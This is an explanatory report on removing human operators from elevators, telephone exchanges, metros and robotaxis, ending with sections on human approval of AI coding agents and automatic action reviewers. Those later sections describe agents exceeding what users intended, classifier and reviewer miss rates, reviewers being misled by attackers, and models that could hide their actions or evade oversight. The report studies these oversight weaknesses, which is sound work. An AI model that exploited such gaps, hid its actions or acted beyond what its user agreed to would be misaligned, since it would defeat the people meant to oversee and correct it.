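Waymo's benchmark uses police-reported crashes in the cities where the company operates, adjusted to reflect where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, the benchmark also accounts for the estimated 32 percent that nobody reports to the police. Waymo publishes these figures itself, but with methods its researchers described in peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes two of those papers. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes. The second covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

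Waymo's later data show the same pattern. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while Waymo had 15. The reduction in rear-end collisions was smaller, from an expected 169 to 88. In many of those, the other driver presumably hit the Waymo, which Waymo could not always prevent by driving better.

Two other sources support this result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent group funded by insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports on a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 88 percent fewer property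 damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims. Waymo's cars are newer than most, which could have made the comparison unfair, but the reductions were still 86 and 90 percent against recent models with modern driver assistance.

A difference this large would be hard to explain away, but the exact percentages depend on the human benchmark. Waymo's own rate of injury crashes was similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Los Angeles (0.86). Its reported improvement was 90 percent in San Francisco and 65 percent in Los Angeles, mainly because the human benchmark was 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Errors in these benchmarks could affect the result more than any recent change in Waymo's driving.

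Empty cars also complicate the comparison. According to Hubbard, Waymo's cars had no passenger for nearly half of their recent miles in California, whereas a car with a human driver always has someone aboard who could be hurt. This probably makes Waymo's injury rate look somewhat better than it should. But it probably doesn't explain most of the difference, because injury crashes involving pedestrians fell by 93 percent, and a pedestrian can be hurt whether or not the car is empty.

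The figures also cover only one company on one kind of road. Waymo drives on urban roads that it has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and the comparison leaves out freeways. They are weak evidence of how another company's software, a heavy truck or a car on a snowy country road would perform.

### Freeways, trucks and the 2026 rules

Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025, after years of testing. On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred it from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymo cars had driven into a closed construction zone on Highway 101. On another freeway, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

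Waymo pointed out that the Highway 101 incidents involved no collision or injury, but a car that enters a construction zone could kill a worker. The DMV can act before anyone is hurt, because its rules define an imminent hazard as a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. It also restricted its freeway service in other states.

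The freeway ban was narrower than Cruise's suspension, since Waymo kept its service on city streets. The DMV's new rules, which took effect in stages from April 28, 2026, let it restrict a company by location, speed, weather or fleet size. They also change what a company must do to remove the driver in the first place:

- **Safety case.** A company must submit one showing that its system poses no unreasonable risk. The DMV evaluates it and can bring in outside experts.
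- **Police and emergencies.** Since July, officers have been able to send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law. A company must answer emergency responders within 30 seconds, and must direct its cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official's message.

The safety case is the biggest change from 2018, when the company mainly had to certify that it was satisfied. But the rules do not define "unreasonable risk", and Covington (2026), a law firm, notes that they leave the DMV wide discretion. The equivalence principle for metros gives builders a clearer standard, because they know which railway they have to match.

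The same rules ended California's ban on driverless heavy trucks. Trucks must complete 500,000 test miles at each stage, ten times as many as cars. The legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a human operator in heavy trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. The Teamsters union, which represents truck drivers, has sued the DMV over the rules (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026). The safety results for Waymo's cars are weak evidence for either side, because a loaded truck takes longer to stop than a car and spends much of its time on freeways.

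Driverless cars can also be a nuisance without hitting anybody. They can block a fire engine, for example, when a human driver would usually move out of the way in seconds. Another new California law allows fines of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi blocks emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and requires stronger operator support from 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

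### Other governments

The US government does not license driverless cars before they carry passengers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets standards for vehicles, requires companies to report crashes, and can order recalls. It has encouraged companies to publish safety assessments, but does not require or approve them. In August 2025 it exempted Amazon's Zoox from federal standards written for cars with a steering wheel and pedals, so that Zoox could demonstrate robotaxis without them. Covington reports that some federal policymakers want to overturn California's new rules, and that parts of them may conflict with federal authority over vehicle design.

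States still decide whether a car needs a driver. Arizona and Texas have let driverless services operate for years, while New York allows testing only with a licensed person in the car. In January 2026 Governor Hochul proposed allowing limited robotaxi services outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan the next month because it lacked support in the legislature. Massachusetts also had no law allowing cars without a human driver in early 2026. Neither state had found Waymo's cars more dangerous than human drivers, and as with subway conductors, the argument was only partly about safety statistics.

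Germany still requires a human supervisor, but that person no longer has to be in the car. Since 2021, the law has allowed driverless cars to operate in approved areas if a "technical supervisor" is available. The supervisor does not drive or watch continuously, but must be able to switch off the system and approve maneuvers it proposes.

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is stricter than Waymo's comparison with the average, because the average includes drunk and reckless drivers. The government planned to allow some pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026 and to apply the full law from late 2027.

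### What remote staff do, and how many cars each supports

California now separates two remote jobs. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the car in real time. A remote assistant gives the car information or a new goal, for example by confirming that a lane is closed, while the automated system keeps driving. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires remote drivers to have a permit and a good driving record, and remote assistants to have a driver's license and company training. Both must be able to stop the car and keep it stopped. A late 2025 draft (California DMV, 2025) extended the same standards to staff who support deployed cars.

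Waymo relies mainly on assistants. When one of its cars cannot interpret a situation, the car sends a request with camera images, and an assistant answers a question or suggests a path. The assistant's role is closer to that of the person on call on a driverless metro than to a safety driver's. If a car does not detect its own mistake, as happened with Cruise's, an assistant who is not already watching cannot stop it. Assistants can also be wrong, as in January 2024, when a Waymo car in San Francisco ran a red light after a remote worker gave it an incorrect instruction.

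California sets no maximum number of cars per remote assistant, but a company must describe how it decides how many people to have available. In 2023 Cruise said it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and that its cars received help 2 to 4 percent of the time. At 3 percent, 20 cars would keep one assistant busy for 60 percent of a shift, which leaves some room for several requests at once.

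Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars. Even if every assistant were always busy, each car could get help only about 2 percent of the time. This suggests that Waymo's cars rarely need a person, though not all of them are on the road at once.

An average is a poor guide to an emergency that affects the whole fleet. In December 2025 a power failure knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some also sent requests for confirmation. The surge of requests slowed responses, and cars stood still at intersections until Waymo suspended its service. With a driver in each car, there would have been as many people to deal with the blackout as there were cars.

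## What did removing the person cost, and who paid?

Owners usually automated to save the large, permanent expense of an operator in every elevator or a driver on every train. They paid for the new equipment and kept most of the savings. When employers cut jobs quickly, the people who held those jobs bore much of the cost, and older workers seem to have lost the most. The best evidence for this comes from two economists who traced telephone operators through the census. The evidence on elevators and metros is thinner.

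### What an elevator operator cost

According to Gray, J. G. Morgan of Otis told building owners in June 1927 that an apartment house with two elevators and 24-hour service would need four operators, who he estimated would together cost about $4,000 a year. That is roughly $75,000 in today's money, or less than $20,000 per operator. To staff both elevators around the clock, each operator would have had to work 84 hours a week, so Morgan presumably expected one elevator to stop at night. Otis sold automatic elevators, so he had no reason to understate the cost of operators.

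By 1963 an owner could save much more by removing an operator. The Empire State Building employed 100 operators for its 74 elevators. Its managers planned to have 58 automatic elevators by the end of 1965, at a cost of $2 million (about $22 million today), and to dismiss 65 operators. They expected to recover the money within five years, which implies a saving of:

$2,000,000 ÷ 5 years ÷ 65 operators ≈ $6,150 per operator per year

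That is between $65,000 and $70,000 today. It is probably a low estimate, because "within five years" could mean sooner and the calculation leaves out interest. With interest at 5 percent, each dismissal would have had to save about $7,100 a year. The plan appeared in a news report of November 29, 1963, which Realtime1960s retells without naming the newspaper, so it is hard to check what the managers included.

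After adjusting for inflation, the implied saving per operator in 1963 was about three and a half times Morgan's figure. At the 1927 cost of an operator, the Empire State Building would have needed more than 17 years to recover its $2 million. The comparison is rough because Morgan's figure is for a typical apartment house and the 1963 figure is for a skyscraper, where operators may have earned more. But it suggests that, besides improvements in the elevators, rising pay gave owners a much stronger reason to automate.

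Converting manual elevators to automatic ones also cost much more than choosing automatic elevators for a new building, where they added only 2.5 percent to the price. Conversion at the Empire State Building was expected to cost about $34,500 per elevator. Owners therefore had a good reason to keep their manual elevators until they wore out.

### How many elevator jobs disappeared

The number of elevator operators in the United States kept growing for more than 60 years after the first push-button patent, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex*.

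| Census year | Elevator operators |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 13,000 |
| 1910 | 25,000 |
| 1920 | 41,000 |
| 1930 | 68,000 |
| 1940 | 87,000 |
| 1950 | 97,000 |
| 1960 | 77,000 |
| 1970 | 37,000 |

Cities were putting up tall buildings faster than owners were removing elevator operators. The number of operators then fell by 62 percent in 20 years, a loss of about 60,000 jobs. Some of those jobs ended without a dismissal, when operators retired or left and owners did not replace them.

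These counts raise some doubt about the union leader Thomas Shortman's figures for New York (35,000 operators in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963). If the national decline was steady during the 1960s, the country had about 65,000 operators in 1963. New York would then have lost 71 percent of its operators while the rest of the country lost only 11 percent (from 62,000 to 55,000). New York's owners may have automated first because they had so many large office buildings and faced such a strong union. But Shortman's numbers are round, and he may have counted different workers from those the census did. He was probably well informed about the city, since a photograph at the Reuther Library shows him at the New York local's negotiations in 1969. His figures are good evidence that the number of operators in New York fell steeply, but they are a weak guide to exactly how far.

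Automation rarely eliminates an occupation. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, traced the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 census to 2010. Many had disappeared, but usually for other reasons. People stopped wanting boardinghouses, for example, and telegraph operators lost their jobs when the telegraph became obsolete. Elevator operator was the only occupation whose disappearance he attributed largely to automation.

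Bessen argues that machines usually take over only some of an occupation's tasks. The work then becomes cheaper, and customers may buy enough extra to keep employment up. In the 19th century, machines took over 98 percent of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers grew because people bought so much more cloth. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers was still growing when Bessen wrote. Cheaper elevator service could not save operators' jobs in this way, because the additional elevators needed no operators.

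Bessen's finding is about occupations that vanished, not the number of people who lost work. An occupation can lose most of its workers and still appear in the census. Bessen also had to judge why each occupation disappeared, and the elevator is a slightly awkward case under his own definitions. He does not count airport ticket kiosks as automation, because the traveler does the work an agent used to do. Elevator riders also took over part of the operator's job when they began pressing the buttons. But machines took over the starting, stopping, leveling and door work, so counting the elevator as automation seems reasonable.

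### What happened to telephone operators

Nobody seems to have traced in any detail what became of the elevator operators. The closest good evidence is *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024), a study of the women who connected telephone calls by hand. In 1920 this was one of the most common jobs for American women, employing about 2 percent of the female workforce. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, then began installing equipment that let callers dial numbers themselves.

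The change was unusually easy to study because it happened quickly within each city and at very different times in similar cities. After two or three years of preparation, workers cut the wires to a city's manual switchboards and connected the new equipment within a few minutes. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill city ten miles away, switched in March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross could compare cities that had switched with similar cities that had not. They concentrated on 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 switched by 1940. They adjusted for population because larger cities tended to switch earlier, and they checked that employment had been following similar trends before the switch.

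The researchers first looked at women who were already operators. These women were hard to follow because most women changed their surnames when they married, so the researchers used genealogists' online family trees to find about 27,000 operators in one census and again in the next, ten years later. They compared operators in cities that switched with those in cities that did not. Where possible, they also compared each operator with other working women of similar age and family situation in the same neighborhood.

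- **Staying in the job.** Operators in cities that switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone company operators ten years later. The gap was 12 to 14 points for women who had been over 25.
- **Working at all.** The women over 25 were also about 7 points less likely to have any job. The effect on younger women was smaller and less certain.
- **Pay.** Among those still working, the typical pay in their new occupations was about 5 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. They were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

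These averages may look small for a change that eliminated most local operators' jobs, partly because many operators were young and would have left within ten years anyway, often to marry. Turnover was as high as 40 percent a year, according to AT&T's internal memos. The pay estimate also uses typical earnings in each occupation, so it misses any woman who stayed in the same kind of work for lower wages.

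In 1933 the US Women's Bureau reported on a smaller survey of 78 operators who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year after the job losses, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found work in other industries, such as shops and offices. The other 27, more than a third, had done neither. Many of the women had been unemployed for a time and then earned less than before. The telephone companies asked local businesses to help find work for the operators.

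Feigenbaum and Gross then looked at young women who entered the labor market later. The number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 percent as soon as a city switched, but the share of young women with jobs hardly changed. More of them became typists, secretaries and waitresses. On average their occupations paid about 1 percent less, or 2 percent less for those aged 16 to 20.

The result for these later workers is less certain than for women who were already operators. The switch eliminated operator jobs for about 0.66 percent of young women in a city. The best estimate of the change in their overall employment is a gain of 0.03 percentage points, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.8 points either way. The data therefore can't quite rule out that every lost operator job meant one fewer young woman at work, though growth in typing and restaurant jobs makes that unlikely. The recovery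 was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places hit hard by the Depression, where fewer other jobs opened up for young women.

Automatic exchanges also created some jobs, but for different people. The equipment needed technicians, who were usually men. The remaining operators handled long-distance calls, information and emergencies. That work required more experience, so the typical operator was older than before.

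It is hard to know whether elevator operators did better or worse than telephone operators. Owners could convert elevators one building at a time, and the change took decades, so operators had longer to find other work. But a man who had run the same elevator for 20 years had more to lose than a 19-year-old at a switchboard. Judging by the losses among older telephone operators, long-serving elevator operators probably did badly unless their employers found them other jobs.

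### What metros saved

A year after Lille's driverless metro opened, its first line had a small staff of 170, who accounted for 38 percent of its operating costs, according to Railway Gazette International's *Lille's Unmanned Metro Celebrates First Birthday* (1984).

As a rough estimate, if 170 employees cost 38 percent of the budget, adding 45 drivers at the same average pay would have raised operating costs by about 10 percent. Keeping a driver on one train for 18 hours a day, seven days a week, takes four or five people once holidays and breaks are included, so 45 drivers could staff about ten trains.

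The 38 percent covers only the cost of running the line. Lille also had to buy platform doors and a control system that could work without drivers, and it counted those as construction costs. So a low wage bill does not by itself show that the driverless line was cheaper overall.

The same problem makes it hard to price the conversions in Paris and Nuremberg. Both cities bought new trains, and Nuremberg would have needed them anyway. Counting the whole purchase as a cost of removing drivers would overstate that cost, but leaving the purchase out would omit the extra cost of trains that can run without a driver. The fair figure is the cost of the conversion minus the cost of the ordinary renewal the city would otherwise have paid for, and minus the value of any extra trains the line could then run.

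The savings also depend on what the company promises its drivers. If a railway with 100 drivers dismisses nobody, has no other vacancies for them, and loses five a year to retirement, it would save only about a quarter as much over the first ten years as it would have by dismissing them all at once. Paris could save money sooner because Line 1's drivers filled vacancies on other lines. In Paris and Nuremberg, publicly owned companies paid for the conversion, so taxpayers and passengers presumably bore most of the cost. Madrid's passengers also lost time during the Line 6 closures.

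Avoiding dismissals shifts some of the harm to people who might have been hired later. The International Socialist Review, a left-wing magazine, wrote in the early 1960s that New York's subway workforce had fallen from 30,000 to 20,000 since 1945 under a policy of no layoffs. When automation removed a job, the worker moved to a vacant one. The magazine called this more humane but noted that it still left the union with fewer workers. The magazine did not separate jobs lost to automation from those lost for other reasons, such as cuts in service. If the people who would otherwise have been hired found other jobs as easily as the young women in Feigenbaum and Gross's study, this was a much smaller harm than dismissing people in mid-career.

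Keeping one employee aboard New York's automatic shuttle used up nearly all the money that automation was expected to save. The Transit Authority had hoped to save $6,000 a year for each job it eliminated, close to the Empire State Building's figure, and the equipment could have paid for itself in about two years. The loss fell mainly on the signaling companies that had paid for most of the experiment.

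### Paying for the operator's other jobs

Some owners who removed operators had to pay other people to do part of the operators' work. In the 1953 case, for example, New York's rent commission required either round-the-clock attendants or lower rents. Staffing one post for all 168 hours of the week takes slightly more than four people working 40 hours each, whether they are attendants or elevator operators. In a building with one elevator running day and night, hiring attendants for one post could therefore have cancelled the whole saving in wages. With two such elevators, it would have cancelled about half.

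The state's terms made the landlord share the savings with the tenants, either as a security service or as lower rent. Cameras were cheaper in buildings that already had a doorman, because he could watch the screen while doing his usual work. This added little to the owner's wage bill but gave the doorman more to do.

Driverless railways have similar expenses, such as extra station staff at Dallas–Fort Worth airport and service staff in Nuremberg. Counting only the drivers who left would overstate the savings on such lines.

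### Paying to keep the person

A few owners decided that operators were worth the money. The New York Sun's *Today's Elevator Operators May Do More Than Just Push Buttons* reported that operators still ran the elevators in a few dozen of New York's most exclusive apartment houses. The residents presumably paid for them through their rent or building charges.

Old equipment can make keeping the person more expensive. The Fine Arts Building in Chicago had operators running Otis elevators that probably dated from 1898. A plan to replace the elevators, announced in 2023, was partly due to trouble with parts, according to Elevator World's *The Closing of the Last Human Operated Elevators in Chicago*. Jacob Harvey, who runs a theater there, said the operators had personal relationships with everyone in the building. The tenants will lose those relationships even if the new elevators are faster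 and cheaper to run.

Public agencies that keep operators have to justify the expense to people who may never use the service. According to Elevator World, New York's transit authority faced protests when it wanted to reassign about two dozen elevator operators at five deep subway stations. Keeping one operator at each station around the clock takes at least 21 people, before allowing for holidays and illness, so two dozen was close to the minimum. Reassigning them would have saved the authority money only if it then hired fewer people for the jobs they moved to.

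The $10 million a year that Governor Hochul cited in her veto is only part of the cost of keeping conductors on New York's subway. It covers additional conductors but not the wages of those already working on most trains, which the authority has to pay with or without the law.

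## Which AI agent actions need a person's approval today, and does the approval work?

Few laws require a person to approve an AI agent's actions. Most approvals happen because a software company built the request into its product or because an employer wants it. These approval prompts resemble the custom that kept operators in automatic elevators, since the company or the user can usually drop them without anyone's permission. The legal requirements cover a much narrower set of decisions, such as refusing to pay for medical care.

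### What the EU will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, its general rule on human oversight, applies only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, education, law enforcement, border control and critical infrastructure, and AI used as a safety component in certain products. The Act has no separate category for agents. An agent must meet the high-risk requirements if its intended use puts it in that class, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* Article 14 would therefore normally cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but not one that edits a programmer's files.

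The company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who do this work must be able, as far as is appropriate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when something is wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
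- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a system and intervene, but it mostly lets the companies involved decide whether an action must wait for a person's approval. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it is considered disproportionate, even though a false match in police work could lead to an arrest.

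A safe stop button may be harder to provide for an agent than for a train. A stopped train is usually safe, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records could leave them in a worse state than if it had finished.

No supplier has to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them. Article 14 will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

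The extra time may not be enough for some agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace. It also warns that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, could lead an agent to evade oversight.

### Insurance denials

American health insurers use AI to help decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, and several states reserve part of that decision for a person. In California, since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional can make the final determination, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Texas bars insurers from using AI to make adverse determinations. Since January 2024, a federal rule has required review by a physician or another suitable professional in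 Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance program for older people.

Seven more states passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). Iowa's law, in force since July, lets AI do the first review of a coverage request. The insurer cannot deny, delay or downgrade the request based solely on the AI's output, and a qualified reviewer makes the final decision. The insurer must explain a denial in writing and name the criteria it used.

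Many of these laws require human review only for denials. An insurer can let software approve a treatment immediately, because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial may leave a patient without the treatment. Reviewers can spend their time on the decisions most likely to hurt someone.

A ban on using AI as the "sole" basis for a denial doesn't specify how much the human reviewer must do, so a reviewer who agrees with the software after a few seconds might comply. Arizona tries to prevent this by requiring an independent review, and Utah will require independent medical judgment from January 2027. Maryland added a different kind of check in June 2026. Insurers there must report adverse decisions every quarter, and the insurance commissioner can investigate a significant increase. This could reveal a bad system even if a doctor had signed every denial.

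### How often people approve agents' requests

Much of the data on voluntary approval comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a programmer's computer. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, originally required the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. The user saw the proposed command before deciding.

Other products require approval less often or in different ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a simple confirmation or hand the action to a person, who can change the details first.

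Claude Code's users approved 93 percent of its requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026 they approved 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks a rate that high suggests many people approve requests without reading them.

People may well be approving requests carelessly, but a high approval rate is weak evidence of that. If nearly all the requests are harmless, a careful person will approve nearly all of them too. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for its coding agent does not get tired, and it approves about 99 percent of what it examines.

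Users' settings are better evidence that they find approval prompts a burden. By June 2026, 62 percent of Claude Code's users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

More experienced users approve fewer actions one by one. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 percent. But the experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of work steps, compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping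 in when something goes wrong.

That would be a move from "in the loop" to "on the loop." However, the figures do not prove that individual users change, because people who trusted agents from the start may have been more likely to stay for 750 sessions. Interrupting also works only if the user notices the problem in time, which they can't do when a command deletes a folder in a fraction of a second.

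Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64 percent said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was 21 percent for actions that read passwords and other sensitive files, and 36 percent for actions that used the internet or connected tools.

Developers who carefully reviewed the code that agents wrote were not much more careful about approving the agents' actions. Among them, 61 percent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading the code afterward will not reveal everything an agent did, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished program.

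The survey's exact percentages may be unreliable. Wu and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media and a paid survey site, and discarded 380 of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too fast. But respondents have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness.

### Replacing the prompt with an automatic check

OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded by letting a second AI system decide on most requests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe OpenAI's version for its coding agent, Codex. It works in three stages:

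1. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where it can read files and edit a chosen folder. Actions inside the sandbox need no approval.
2. If Codex needs to do something outside the sandbox, a separate AI agent considers what the user asked for, the security policy and the damage the action could cause. It then approves or denies the action.
3. After a denial, Codex looks for a safer way to do the job. If it can't find one, it stops and asks the user.

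In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found another way in four of the denied cases and asked the user in the other three. Without the reviewer, the user would have had 720 prompts instead of three.

Anthropic's similar "auto mode" uses a classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into safe and risky, to block actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, and in October the company announced it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

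These checks also miss some actions they should catch. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifier let through 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

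OpenAI's reviewer missed about 10 percent of similar cases in a test with artificial examples. Trębacz and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes mislead the reviewer, and that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides what it is doing. Users are now on call, like staff who no longer ride in a metro train's cab, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

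### Do people catch dangerous commands?

To test whether approval works, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. They rejected the command 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

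Anthropic's figures also make it possible to work out how much the two checks overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of them. Also requiring a person to approve every command would have added almost nothing, raising the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943, or from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

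People may do better in real work, since the testers had none of their own files at stake and may have assumed that a study would not let them do damage. Anthropic also benefits if users accept auto mode, since it reports that business customers who use it propose about 25 percent more code changes. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent, so the result means little without the rate of false alarms. In Anthropic's earlier test, that rate was only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions.

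The testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Low stakes do not easily explain this decline. It is approval fatigue, in which people who have to answer many requests stop paying attention to them. Automation bias can make it worse, because a long run of harmless requests gives people a reason to trust the next one.

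*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points to another difficulty: the person approving the actions is also trying to get something done. Unlike an elevator inspector, who doesn't need the elevator to get anywhere, a programmer who rejects a command delays their own work.

Some approval prompts don't give even an attentive person enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. In one case, the agent asked to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but starts a program whose contents the prompt does not show. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they cannot show how often prompts prevented damage.

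### Do people catch mistakes in finished work?

Checking an agent's finished work gives people more time and more to look at, but they still miss a lot. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent to write six short programs. Two were correct, two failed built-in tests, and two passed the tests but had a silent defect, either breaking a written requirement or failing in an unusual case. The researchers had told the participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

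The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39 percent). More skilled programmers did better, but even the advanced ones missed 43 percent. In 34 of the 43 misses, the person rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers whether they are sure is a weak safeguard.

Participants readily noticed the programs that failed the tests, and this seems to have made them more alert for a short time. When the very next task contained a silent defect, they fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct program came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. These samples are too small to show how quickly alertness fades. But they suggest that supervisors may be less alert to a better agent's failures, because those failures come further apart.

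Participants also did better in the second half of the experiment, after the researchers showed them how their first three programs had turned out. They fixed 51 percent of silent defects, up from 28 percent in the first half. Practice may explain part of the gain. Few people who approve agents' actions at work get similar feedback about which of their approvals were mistakes.

### Does expertise help?

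Medical studies have tested people with far more training. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with and without help from an AI model. The help raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But when a physician had the right answer and the model gave a wrong one, the physician rejected it only 65 percent of the time.

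Citations made physicians more likely to accept the model's advice whether it was right or wrong. When the model cited a source, physicians who had been wrong adopted its correct answer 77 percent of the time, up from 34 percent without a citation. But the share who resisted a wrong answer fell from 92 to 35 percent. Adding explanations to approval prompts may cause the same problem, because a convincing explanation can persuade people to approve a bad action as well as a good one.

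Experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

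*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much lower rate. Pathologists estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumor, then saw an AI estimate. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent. This rate is hard to compare with the others because the 560 assessments include ones where the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong. Correct advice led pathologists to fix a mistake in 29 assessments, so the AI caused slightly more harmful changes than helpful ones.

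People also defer to AI more when disagreeing takes more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favorably. Most approval prompts also make rejecting harder than approving, since approving takes one click and rejecting means working out what to do instead.

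Article 14's requirement that overseers "remain aware" of automation bias looks weak given this evidence. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70 percent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of the rest. Knowing about the problems probably did not cause the carelessness, and knowing about incidents is not quite the same as knowing about automation bias. But the survey gives no reason to expect that a warning in a training course will be enough to make overseers review actions closely.

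### Can a weak safeguard do harm?

Several critics argue that an approval requirement can do harm, so it may not be worth keeping just because catching a few errors is better than catching none.

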